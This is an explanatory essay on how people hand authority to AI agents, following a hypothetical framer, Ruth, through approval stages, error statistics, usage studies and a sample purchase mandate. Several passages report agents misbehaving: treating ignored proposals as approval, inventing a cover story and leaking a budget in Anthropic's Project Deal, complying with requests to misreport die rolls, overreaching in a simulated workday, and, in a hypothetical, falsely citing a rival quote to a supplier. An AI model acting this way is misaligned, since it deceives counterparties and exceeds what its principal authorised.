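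| Acting alone | Renews and adds a line to the log | It has already renewed | Observer |

The match is rough. Ruth would approve every renewal, for example, while an approver in the essay sees only some of the agent's actions.

The biggest change comes when the assistant can act unless Ruth stops it, because her silence now counts as a yes. The agents Chen and colleagues tested wrongly treated ignored proposals as accepted. At this stage an assistant would be right to treat silence as acceptance, but only if Ruth has explicitly agreed to the arrangement and to the kinds of renewal it covers.

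Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision and doesn't simply follow from its capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let an agent with only a calculator run unsupervised all day. So Ruth can limit what the assistant has access to, such as her bank card, and separately limit what it does without asking. If she loosens both limits in the same week and something goes wrong, she'll find it harder to tell which change was the mistake.

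She can also choose a different stage for each kind of work. The assistant might answer questions about opening hours on its own but only draft replies to complaints.

### What evidence each step needs

Ruth needs little evidence before she accepts suggestions, because she can ignore a bad one. An afternoon of testing is enough.

Before Ruth lets the assistant act after approval, she needs to know that it waits for her answer and that she can see from its requests what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with agents that could change people's files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside it run. Ruth would face the same problem if the assistant asked, "Renew the card terminal at £22 a month?"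 and left out that the new contract runs for three years. She can check for this by comparing the first few requests she approves with the contracts that result.

Letting the assistant act unless Ruth stops it requires more. Its choices should match the ones she makes before seeing them, as in the held-out test. Its notices also have to reach her in time, and she has to read them. To check that she does, she could have the assistant occasionally send an absurd notice, such as one for a £900 magazine subscription, with payment switched off for that item. If she doesn't object, she is no longer supervising that kind of renewal.

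For an assistant to act alone, its error rate has to be low enough that checking each decision isn't worth the user's time. The user also needs a way to find errors afterwards, such as reading a random sample of the log each month.

Ruth wouldn't have to gather all of this herself if someone else tested the assistant. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To find the level, testers would first run the agent with no help. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. A change of tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. Ruth could likewise move the assistant back a stage after an update until it has a new record.

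However, an agent might need help in the proposed test either because its developers designed it to ask or because it is bad at the task. The result therefore combines autonomy and capability, although the essay's main argument is that they are separate. Ruth also couldn't learn from a certificate whether the assistant chooses as she would.

### What 30 tasks without an error show

Suppose the assistant handles 30 small renewals and Ruth finds no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n tasks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest error rate that would still produce such a run one time in twenty, she can solve

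(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 clean tasks, the limit is about 3/30, or 10%. The true rate may be far lower, but 30 tasks are too few to establish that. If Ruth handed over 200 similar renewals, a 10% error rate would mean about 20 wrong ones. A single error among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

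Whether 10% is good enough depends on the stage. In the earlier calculation, a wrong renewal cost Ruth 20 units on average and checking a decision cost 2. Suppose that reading a notice costs her 0.5, and that she stops half of the errors that way. Her average loss per renewal would then be:

| Stage | Formula, with error rate e | At 3% errors | At 10% errors | At 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
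| Acting after approval | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Acting unless stopped | 0.5 + 10e | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Acting alone | 20e | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Having the assistant give notice and then act unless stopped costs her least when its error rate is between 5% and 15%. By the rule of three, she needs about 20 tasks without an error to be 95% confident the rate is below 15%, and about 60 to be that confident it is below 5%. Her 30 tasks are enough for her to switch to notices but not enough for the assistant to act alone. These figures leave out rare, expensive decisions like the three-year terminal contract.

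The rule is about actual errors, but Ruth can only count the ones she notices. If she would notice only half of them, 30 tasks with no visible error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 20%. This is a particular problem with contracts, which she finds baffling.

The rule also applies only to the kind of task she counted, so thirty error-free renewals give no upper limit for the assistant's error rate on complaints. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, sorted prompts into 30 types, using a public collection of comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers. The models that tended to win differed substantially from one type to another, and knowing the type helped to predict the winner. This result supports keeping a separate tally for each kind of work, although it is based on people's preferences rather than error rates.

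Someone still has to decide which kind a task belongs to. A letter from Ruth's landlord about a rent review could look like routine mail. Gu proposes a procedure in which the system shows the user how it has classified a request and lets them correct it before work starts. Ruth could at least tell the assistant to ask her about anything that doesn't clearly fit a category she has already tested.

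### How users of a coding agent extended authority

Few people keep tallies like this, but many delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports this pattern among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

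Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users can refuse an action when the agent asks, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Ruth would do roughly the same if the assistant acted unless she stopped it.

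Many interruptions have little to do with supervision. Anthropic had its model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person was adding missing technical context or correcting something. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help. Different people could also be responsible for the rise in each average. The figures show that experienced users as a group still step in, but not that they catch as many mistakes as people who approve each action.

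Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects steadily growing trust. It also has some evidence that the agent's results improved as it worked more independently. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the model itself judged what counted as success, and the product was improving over the same months.

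### Familiarity, selection and fatigue

The rise in automatic approval may have causes besides trust. Some new users may not have found the setting yet. Anthropic acknowledges that its default pushes beginners towards approving each action, so part of the rise may come from people setting up the product the way they would have wanted it from the start.

Selection could produce the same trend even if nobody changed their mind. People who dislike approval requests may well switch them off and keep using the agent, while people who distrust it leave. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If all 20 are still using it a year later but only 30 of the other 80 are, the share who approve automatically will have risen from 20% to 40%. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

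Fatigue is another likely reason people turn on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the incidents in 80 of its 290 reports partly to automatic approval, and describes people who turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Incident reports can't show how common this is, because people don't file them when automatic approval works.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the code may not reveal a harmful action, because one such as deleting a file may leave no trace there. Similarly, Ruth might carefully edit every reply to a customer and still click "yes" when the assistant asks for access to another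 folder.

Two other survey results are hard to explain if trust follows the agent's record. Autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, and developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Wu and colleagues didn't test why. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to answer. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and the researchers rejected about two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had completed them too quickly.

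Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. Their answers depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment it was running in. Time pressure affected how closely they checked its work. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. They also want systems to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If Ruth turns down a renewal because she wants to look at it after lunch, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she wants to leave the supplier.

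To test whether fatigue or trust is the better explanation, researchers could randomly vary how many requests new users receive, keep the agent's error rate the same, and measure trust every week. If more requests led people to switch on automatic approval with no change in their trust, fatigue would explain the difference. If people mostly switched it on after a run of good results, trust would be the better explanation. Trust probably accounts for part of the rise from 20% to 40%, but how much is not yet known.

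### Knowing the task

How much people delegate also depends on how well they know the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

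This suggests that Ruth could also divide authority by deciding which suppliers to keep and leaving the paperwork to the assistant. That division is less safe for her than for a programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works. A small detail on a renewal form, such as which of two boxes is ticked, could commit her to a supplier for three years.

The model also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. In a typical expert session, each prompt led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 in a typical novice session, a difference of 140%. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work and the people doing it. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the month, the person's occupation and the type of model, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

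Sessions with more expert users also tended to have better results. After similar adjustments, 15% of novice sessions showed clear evidence of success, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time.

These findings rely on a model that judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. It rated people as more expert if they gave precise directions and corrected the agent, and it counted a person's explicit approval as one sign of success. A session that was going well might make someone look more expert than they were. The study also can't show what happened to the code afterwards.

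These results may be consistent with the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people who were confident in their own ability delegated less. Those participants could only hand over a whole question or keep it, whereas an expert who writes detailed instructions can give an agent a lot to do at once and still decide most of what matters. The expert's twelve actions per prompt may therefore reflect fuller instructions rather than less control. Ruth could safely hand over a large batch of customer replies because she can say exactly what she wants and would spot a bad one, but she is more like the novice with her contracts.

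### Trusting an answer and delegating the next task

Usage records don't show how much people trusted the agent. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) measured both trust and intended delegation. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered questions about the order of events. After each video, they saw an answer presented as an AI system's and rated their trust from 0 to 4. They also said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result independently, or delegate fully.

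When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. That would raise a 9% chance of choosing the stronger option to about 60%. The true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 31.

Even so, most people who trusted an answer still wanted to check the next one. Over all 392 trials, they chose checking 59% of the time, rejection 29% and full delegation 12%. The choices at each level of trust show how the two differ:

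| Trust rating | Trials | Chose full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 175 | 3 (2%) |
| 3 | 153 | 18 (12%) |
| 4 | 64 | 27 (42%) |

In this experiment, people almost never delegated fully without high trust, but high trust usually wasn't enough. Asking Ruth only whether she trusts the assistant would reveal little about whether she reads its emails before they go out.

Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on. The odds of a stronger choice rose by 22% with each task, although trust showed no matching trend. Participants may have been learning, getting comfortable or getting tired, and the study doesn't show which. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. It fits the idea that experience alone can increase delegation, but the evidence is slight, and participants were only saying what they would do, so their choices neither saved them work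 nor exposed them to loss.

Some participants also saw an editable diagram of the events behind the answer. They seemed more willing to delegate, but their choices didn't match their trust any more closely. The groups were small, so this finding too is tentative. If it holds up, a provider that shows Ruth more of the assistant's working might make her more willing to delegate without making her better at choosing what to delegate.

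### What surveys found

Surveys of the general public show that use of AI has grown over a longer period while trust has not. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March 2026. Of these, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025, and use for analysing data rose from 17% to 27%. But only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% in 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables). The share who thought they could hardly ever trust it went from 24% to 27%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The university ran the poll with its schools of computing and business and names no outside sponsor.

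EY (2026) surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets and found that 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months. For example, 10% had used an agent to buy something, and 11% let AI refill a shopping basket or manage banking tasks. EY attributes the spread of AI more to familiarity from everyday, low-stakes uses such as route planning than to growing trust. But 66% of respondents worried about someone hacking AI systems.

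EY, an accounting and consulting firm, carried out the survey through its own research unit and has a commercial interest in telling businesses that autonomous AI has arrived. The 16% figure also covers a broad category, and EY's examples include rides in self-driving taxis. EY's announcement compares adoption with trust but gives no figure for how trust has changed.

### Does trust come before delegation?

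The Quinnipiac survey asked about uses such as research, writing and data analysis, which don't require giving AI any authority to act, so its results don't show that people delegate without trust. Someone who distrusts an AI system's answers can still use it to research a holiday and check everything before booking. The trust question also asked about AI-generated information in general, so a person could report low trust and still trust one assistant with one task.

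At the level of a single task, trust and delegation go together. Chiatti and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues both found that the same person delegated more when they thought better of the system. But delegation can also increase when trust stays the same. Biswas and colleagues describe a classic view from automation research that people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves. Anything that makes doing the work themselves less attractive can therefore lead them to delegate more.

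In the earlier example, a finished task is worth £100 to Ruth and costs her £40 of her own time or £10 to delegate, so she should delegate only if the assistant's chance of success, p, is above 70%. In December, when Christmas orders pile up, the same task costs her £60 of time. Doing it herself then leaves her £40 better off, so delegating is worthwhile if 100p − 10 is more than 40, which means p is above 50%. If she thinks the assistant has a 60% chance of success, she'll do the task herself in October and delegate it in December, even though her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed.

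Delegation can also come before trust and produce it. Ruth doesn't need much trust to hand over the magazine subscriptions, because mistakes there do little harm, and she will soon have a record that justifies trusting the assistant with them. This would be a problem only if she took the record as a reason to trust it with contracts. Trust by itself is a poor reason to extend the assistant's authority, because it may have come from habit or from too many approval requests.

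### Limits in place of understanding

If people can begin with so little trust, perhaps they don't need much understanding either. Ruth sends parcels with couriers and keeps money in a bank without knowing how either organisation works. She could treat the assistant the same way. If she gave it a card with a £150 monthly limit, it couldn't spend more than that on the card, even if it misunderstood her. She would know this on the first day, without a tally or a test. If she restricted it to subscriptions she can cancel, she could get out of most bad decisions. And if the provider had to pay for certain mistakes, it would have a reason to prevent them. The provider also sees errors across all its customers, so it can find out why the system fails more easily than Ruth can.

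Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from agents built on its models were irreversible. Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they accept that it may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world.

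The main difficulty is that an agent can stay within its limits and still do something its principal never intended. A spending limit wouldn't stop the assistant from sending an insulting letter, which costs nothing. Ruth could write a rule against it only if she had thought of the possibility, which requires some idea of how the assistant behaves. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students, examines whether people's dissatisfaction comes from such overreach or from plain errors. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Approval didn't work well either, since a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

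Reversing a decision also takes some understanding. Ruth has to notice the mistake before the cancellation period ends, and if she reads her bank statement once a month, a fortnight's notice may be no use to her. She also has to recognise it as a mistake, which is difficult with a contract she couldn't have judged herself. Anthropic's 0.8% doesn't help her much, because nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where people can often undo a change. The company's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so an assistant that sends 40 replies a week for her takes 40 irreversible actions a week.

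A liability claim could recover money, but not a lost customer or supplier. It would also depend on what Ruth had authorised. She wrote, "Renew the contracts as they come up", and the provider could fairly point out that the assistant did just that. The provider may understand the system far better than Ruth does, but only she knows which renewals she would have refused. To show that a renewal went beyond her instructions, she would need a record of what she and the assistant had agreed.

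Limits can therefore replace more of the understanding Ruth needs for some tasks than for others. For a £6 magazine subscription that she can cancel at any time, they can replace almost all of it, so she could hand over those subscriptions on the first day and collect the 20 or 60 test cases at little risk. No spending cap or refund would make it safe to let the assistant answer a customer's solicitor, so she should keep approving those replies even if the assistant has a perfect record on magazines.

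## Handing over decisions

Ruth is starting with magazine subscriptions because she can cancel them. Early users of one AI agent also rarely let it commit their money, though they gave it many other tasks.

### What people hand over

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and fill in forms for its user. They selected 100,000 people who had used the agent between July and October 2025, and used software to classify every request on which the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of requests. When people shopped, planned a trip or dealt with email, they mostly had the agent look things up, though one request could involve both searching and a final step.

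| Subject of the request | Involved searching | Involved the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 72% | 5% or less bought something |
| Services | 55% | 20% bought something |
| Flights and transport | 93% | 10% booked |
| Lodging | 93% | 6% booked |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% booked |
| Email | 49% | 10% sent a message |

Purchases, bookings and share trades together made up at most about 1.3% of requests. Sending emails, other messages and requests to connect on professional networks made up about 3%, and filling in job applications another 2.3%. People may have been more willing to let the agent write for them than make payments for them, but they also send messages far more often than they buy things.

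The low share of purchases doesn't show that people distrusted the agent with money, since someone may look at thirty hotels before booking one, and Comet's users could finish the booking themselves in the same browser. The users were early adopters, and five of the six researchers worked for Perplexity, which makes Comet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, describes the move to agents as rapid but uneven, so the Comet figures may already be out of date.

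People who let an agent make payments may have to rely entirely on how they worded the request. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet continues on its own after the user starts it, while ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations.

### Why no instruction covers every case

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Almost every contract is incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing down even the likely cases takes time. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that instructions to an AI agent have the same problem.

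Even a small choice can involve many cases. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes hotel rooms by seven features, including the view, the floor and the price. These combine into 480 rooms and 114,960 possible pairs. Nobody would write an instruction for each pair, but a traveller could say how much more she would pay for each of the six features other than price. Those six amounts would be enough to predict her choice in nearly every pair, as long as the value she places on one feature doesn't depend on the others.

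Contracts between firms often specify who decides matters the contract doesn't cover. The instruction "Renew the contracts as they come up" doesn't specify anyone, so in practice the assistant decides, because it gets to the renewal before Ruth does.

Ruth could instead write a mandate that helps the assistant with cases she hasn't thought of. It should start with the goal and the reason for it. If she writes "make sure the shop can take cards at a reasonable cost" rather than "renew the card terminal", the assistant can consider a cheaper company. Limits then rule out some options, such as contracts that cost over £25 a month or last longer than a year. Trade-offs rank the options that are left. For example, Ruth might pay £3 a month more for a contract she can cancel at any time. If she gives limits but no trade-offs, the assistant can choose anything within the limits, and she may end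 up paying the full £25.

A mandate should also forbid some ways of getting the result, such as inventing a rival quote, and specify when the assistant must check with Ruth. "Ask me if you're unsure" works only if the assistant notices that it is unsure. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reports a study in which 31 people tried typical tasks on two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The users were generally impressed, but the paper concludes that the agents lacked the metacognitive abilities (roughly, keeping track of what they know and how well they are doing) that collaboration requires. Newer agents may be better at this, but Ruth would still do better with a condition that the assistant can check in the contract, such as a price rise of more than 5%.

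### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that AI agents can complete trades for people with only brief instructions. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to trade with. Its AI model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised goods, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program. They couldn't consult the people they represented, even in a bidding war or before agreeing to a sale.

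In a week, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. They were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

Four markets ran at the same time, but people carried out the deals only in this one. In this market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. This let the researchers compare how strong and weak agents did with the same goods and instructions.

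The stronger agents got better prices. For the same item, an Opus agent received $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20 average price. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent was selling it and $38 when a Haiku agent was. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price differences may be somewhat overstated if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

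People didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Before answering, participants saw their results from all four markets, but not which model had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

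With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for the Opus results. An average close to 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. But someone could plausibly miss the difference, because $38 for a broken bike looks reasonable on its own. Ruth would have the same trouble judging a single purchase and would need to see what similar things had sold for.

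One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while others wanted theirs to be friendly. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what it sold for or what a buyer paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap.

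The researchers didn't assign the instructions at random, and they used Claude to decide which were aggressive. They also cite a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results, so tone may matter in other markets. Still, Ruth shouldn't expect "drive a hard bargain" to replace a maximum price.

The agents could follow instructions about style very closely. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so across its adverts. It also revealed its budget to every seller by writing in an advert for a bike that it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house.

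One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modeled his preferences so accurately, but he had no use for a second snowboard. A person's tastes are a poor guide to what they want to buy unless the agent also has information about what they already own.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents. They traded small things with colleagues, using money from their employer, so they had little reason to cheat. The 186 deals therefore show only that agents can run a market under friendly conditions. The price gap between the two models is stronger evidence because participants were assigned a model at random. Anthropic also says it does not think anyone should leave people out completely when using agents in the real world.

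### What fills the gaps

A ten-minute interview leaves many decisions open, and an agent that can't ask follow-up questions has to make them anyway. When it has no information about what the person wants, the model's own tendencies can determine what it chooses.

Attitude to risk is one such tendency. Buchanan and Foster had 12 language models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models answered with a single letter. From their choices, the researchers estimated β in

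V = μ − βR

Here V is the value a model attaches to an investment, μ is the expected return, R is the risk and β is how heavily the risk counts against the investment. Every model was averse to risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. By these estimates, the least cautious model would choose an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% over one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while the most cautious would make the opposite choice. Both were small open models. For the commercial models, β ranged from about 0.004 to 0.007.

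The models always rejected an investment that was worse on both counts. Adding such an investment to the list, or reordering the options, could still change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two, but this shift would affect the decision only when the model was nearly indifferent between them. The models had to answer immediately, and an agent that reasons first might choose differently.

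Suppose Ruth asks for "the best electricity tariff" and the assistant finds a fixed one and a variable one that is cheaper on average. The assistant's attitude to risk could determine which it picks, although Ruth never chose that attitude and might not share it. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model to closely match a chosen attitude to risk. Ruth can't retrain her assistant, but she can tell it how much extra she would pay for a fixed price.

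Models also put their own prices on things. Reusens and colleagues asked three models to choose hotel rooms for a user in 240 pairs, first without any information about the user. They then worked out how much extra the choices implied for each feature:

extra payment = effect of the feature on the choice / effect of one more dollar on the choice

The figures in the first column below come from an earlier survey of people's preferences at a Hong Kong hotel. They give a sense of scale and aren't a set of right answers.

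| Extra per night, in Hong Kong dollars | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

All three models gave less weight than people did to the view and more to the club. One reason may be that the club had a long description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut the description, Llama's figure for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. A seller could exploit this by writing long descriptions of whatever it wants to charge for.

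Information about the user changed the figures a lot, and sometimes too much. When Gemini was told that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, it chose the cheapest room every time. When it was told that the user was on a business trip, and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable, its choices implied paying HK$92,562 a night for the club, although the most expensive room cost HK$3,200. The figure is so large because it was calculated by dividing by the effect of price, which was almost zero, so it really means that price barely affected Gemini's choices.

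Past choices could have a similar effect. After the models were given three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room, their figures for the club rose to between six and ten times the original level. Ruth should name an amount rather than rely on her old orders or describe herself as careful with money or fussy about quality.

Even when Ruth states her preferences clearly, they may not settle a choice. Suppose she wants four things from a new glass supplier, in this order: next-day delivery, a low price, refunds for broken sheets and paper invoices. One supplier offers next-day delivery and paper invoices, and another offers a low price and refunds. Her ranking doesn't show which pair she would prefer.

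Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, long lists of ranked preferences and asked questions about them, some of which couldn't be answered from the lists. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, and in several settings almost never identified them as unanswerable. When comparing bundles like the two suppliers' offers, all four nearly always chose the one containing the top-ranked item, even when it was the only item in its bundle and the other bundle had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were assuming a rule.

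Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer often helped. On one type of question, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tended to choose that answer even when the list contained enough information. The lists had 50 items or more, so models may do better with lists of four. Ruth should still tell the assistant that it may report a tie, and what to do if it finds one.

Other framers may use the same model as Ruth. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) presents no new data but cites early evidence that agents can concentrate demand on a few products and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. If every framer in town asked it for "good glass at a fair price", they might all end up with one supplier, then all leave that supplier when the model was updated.

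### When an agent takes a hint

An agent that fills the gaps in its instructions exactly as its principal would like can cause a different problem, because it may act on wishes she would rather not state. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this problem. In the main task, people privately watched ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by having a 2 reported as a 6.

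The first experiment had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

| How people did it | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

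In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. People who turn a dial towards profit can get the machine to lie without spelling out the lie, as they would have to in a written rule. The methods also differed in how many dishonest choices they offered, which may explain part of the drop in honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings put accuracy entirely first. But the main results also held for the average numbers reported, which don't depend on how the researchers classed each setting.

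Most people instruct an assistant in their own words, so in a third experiment 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. The participants judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters judged that 40% did. There was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The 975 people who acted as agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though following instructions paid more. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The results for the dial are less likely to become outdated, because they concern what people ask for when they don't have to say it outright.

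Suppose Ruth writes, "Get the glass supplier back to last year's price, whatever it takes." The assistant knows from her mail that she is worried about money and has been looking for other quotes. It falsely tells the supplier that she has a cheaper offer. Ruth gets her price without having asked for a lie. A bookkeeper might have refused, and she would then have had to face what she was asking for. The better an assistant infers what she wants, the less she needs to say, and the easier it becomes for her to benefit from dishonesty without facing it.

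Köbis and colleagues also tested ways to stop the models from cheating. They tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. The ban worked best when they added it to the end of the person's own instructions, though it didn't always stop the cheating. They call this method the least scalable, since someone has to write a separate ban for each task. This matters much less for Ruth, who is writing instructions for only one task. Once she has written "don't invent other offers", she also can't quietly hope that the assistant will invent them.

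### A mandate for one purchase

Ruth wants a second-hand mount cutter, the machine that cuts the card window around a picture. She is willing to let the assistant find one, negotiate with the seller by message and pay. A bad mount cutter would cost her a few hundred pounds, so she writes more than she would for a £6 magazine.

| What Ruth writes | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Buy one used mount cutter that takes boards 120 cm long. I'm turning away large prints because mine is too short. | A bargain that is too small. Her reason also helps the assistant judge features she hasn't listed. |
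| I already have an 80 cm cutter and I'm keeping it. | A second copy of something she owns, like the snowboard. |
| Spend at most £600 including delivery, by 30 April. If nothing suits, buy nothing. | Charges on top of the price, and a poor purchase just to finish the task. |
| A recent service is worth £80 to me, and delivery to the shop is worth £50. | The model's own prices for these features, which a long description can push up. |
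| I'd pay £60 more for a machine I can return. | The model's own attitude to risk. |
| If two machines are within £30 of each other after these adjustments, show me both before you buy. | An unstated rule for choosing between close options. |
| Don't tell sellers anything untrue about me or other offers. Don't tell them my limit. | Invented quotes, invented stories, and a seller who raises the price to £600. |
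| Ask me before paying if the seller wants a bank transfer or the listing doesn't give the length. If I don't reply, don't buy. | Payments she may not recover, guesses about missing facts, and an assistant that takes silence as a yes. |
| Afterwards, send me your messages and the two next-best listings. | A bad deal that looks fair because she has nothing to compare it with. |

She should also put the £600 limit on the card itself, in case the assistant exceeds its mandate.

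Suppose the assistant finds two machines of the right length, neither of which Ruth could return. One costs £480 and has had a recent service, but she would have to collect it. The other costs £430 including delivery and has no service record. Subtracting what she said each feature was worth gives £400 for the first and £380 for the second. The second is better by only £20, so the assistant should send her both listings and wait.

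## Letting an AI system speak for a person

To buy the mount cutter, the assistant has to write to sellers, who will form beliefs about Ruth from its messages. A seller who reads "I can collect it on Thursday" will keep Thursday free for her. If the assistant adds that she is turning away large prints, the seller also learns how badly she needs the machine. The assistant could choose the same machine Ruth would have chosen and still promise too much, reveal something private or sound nothing like her.

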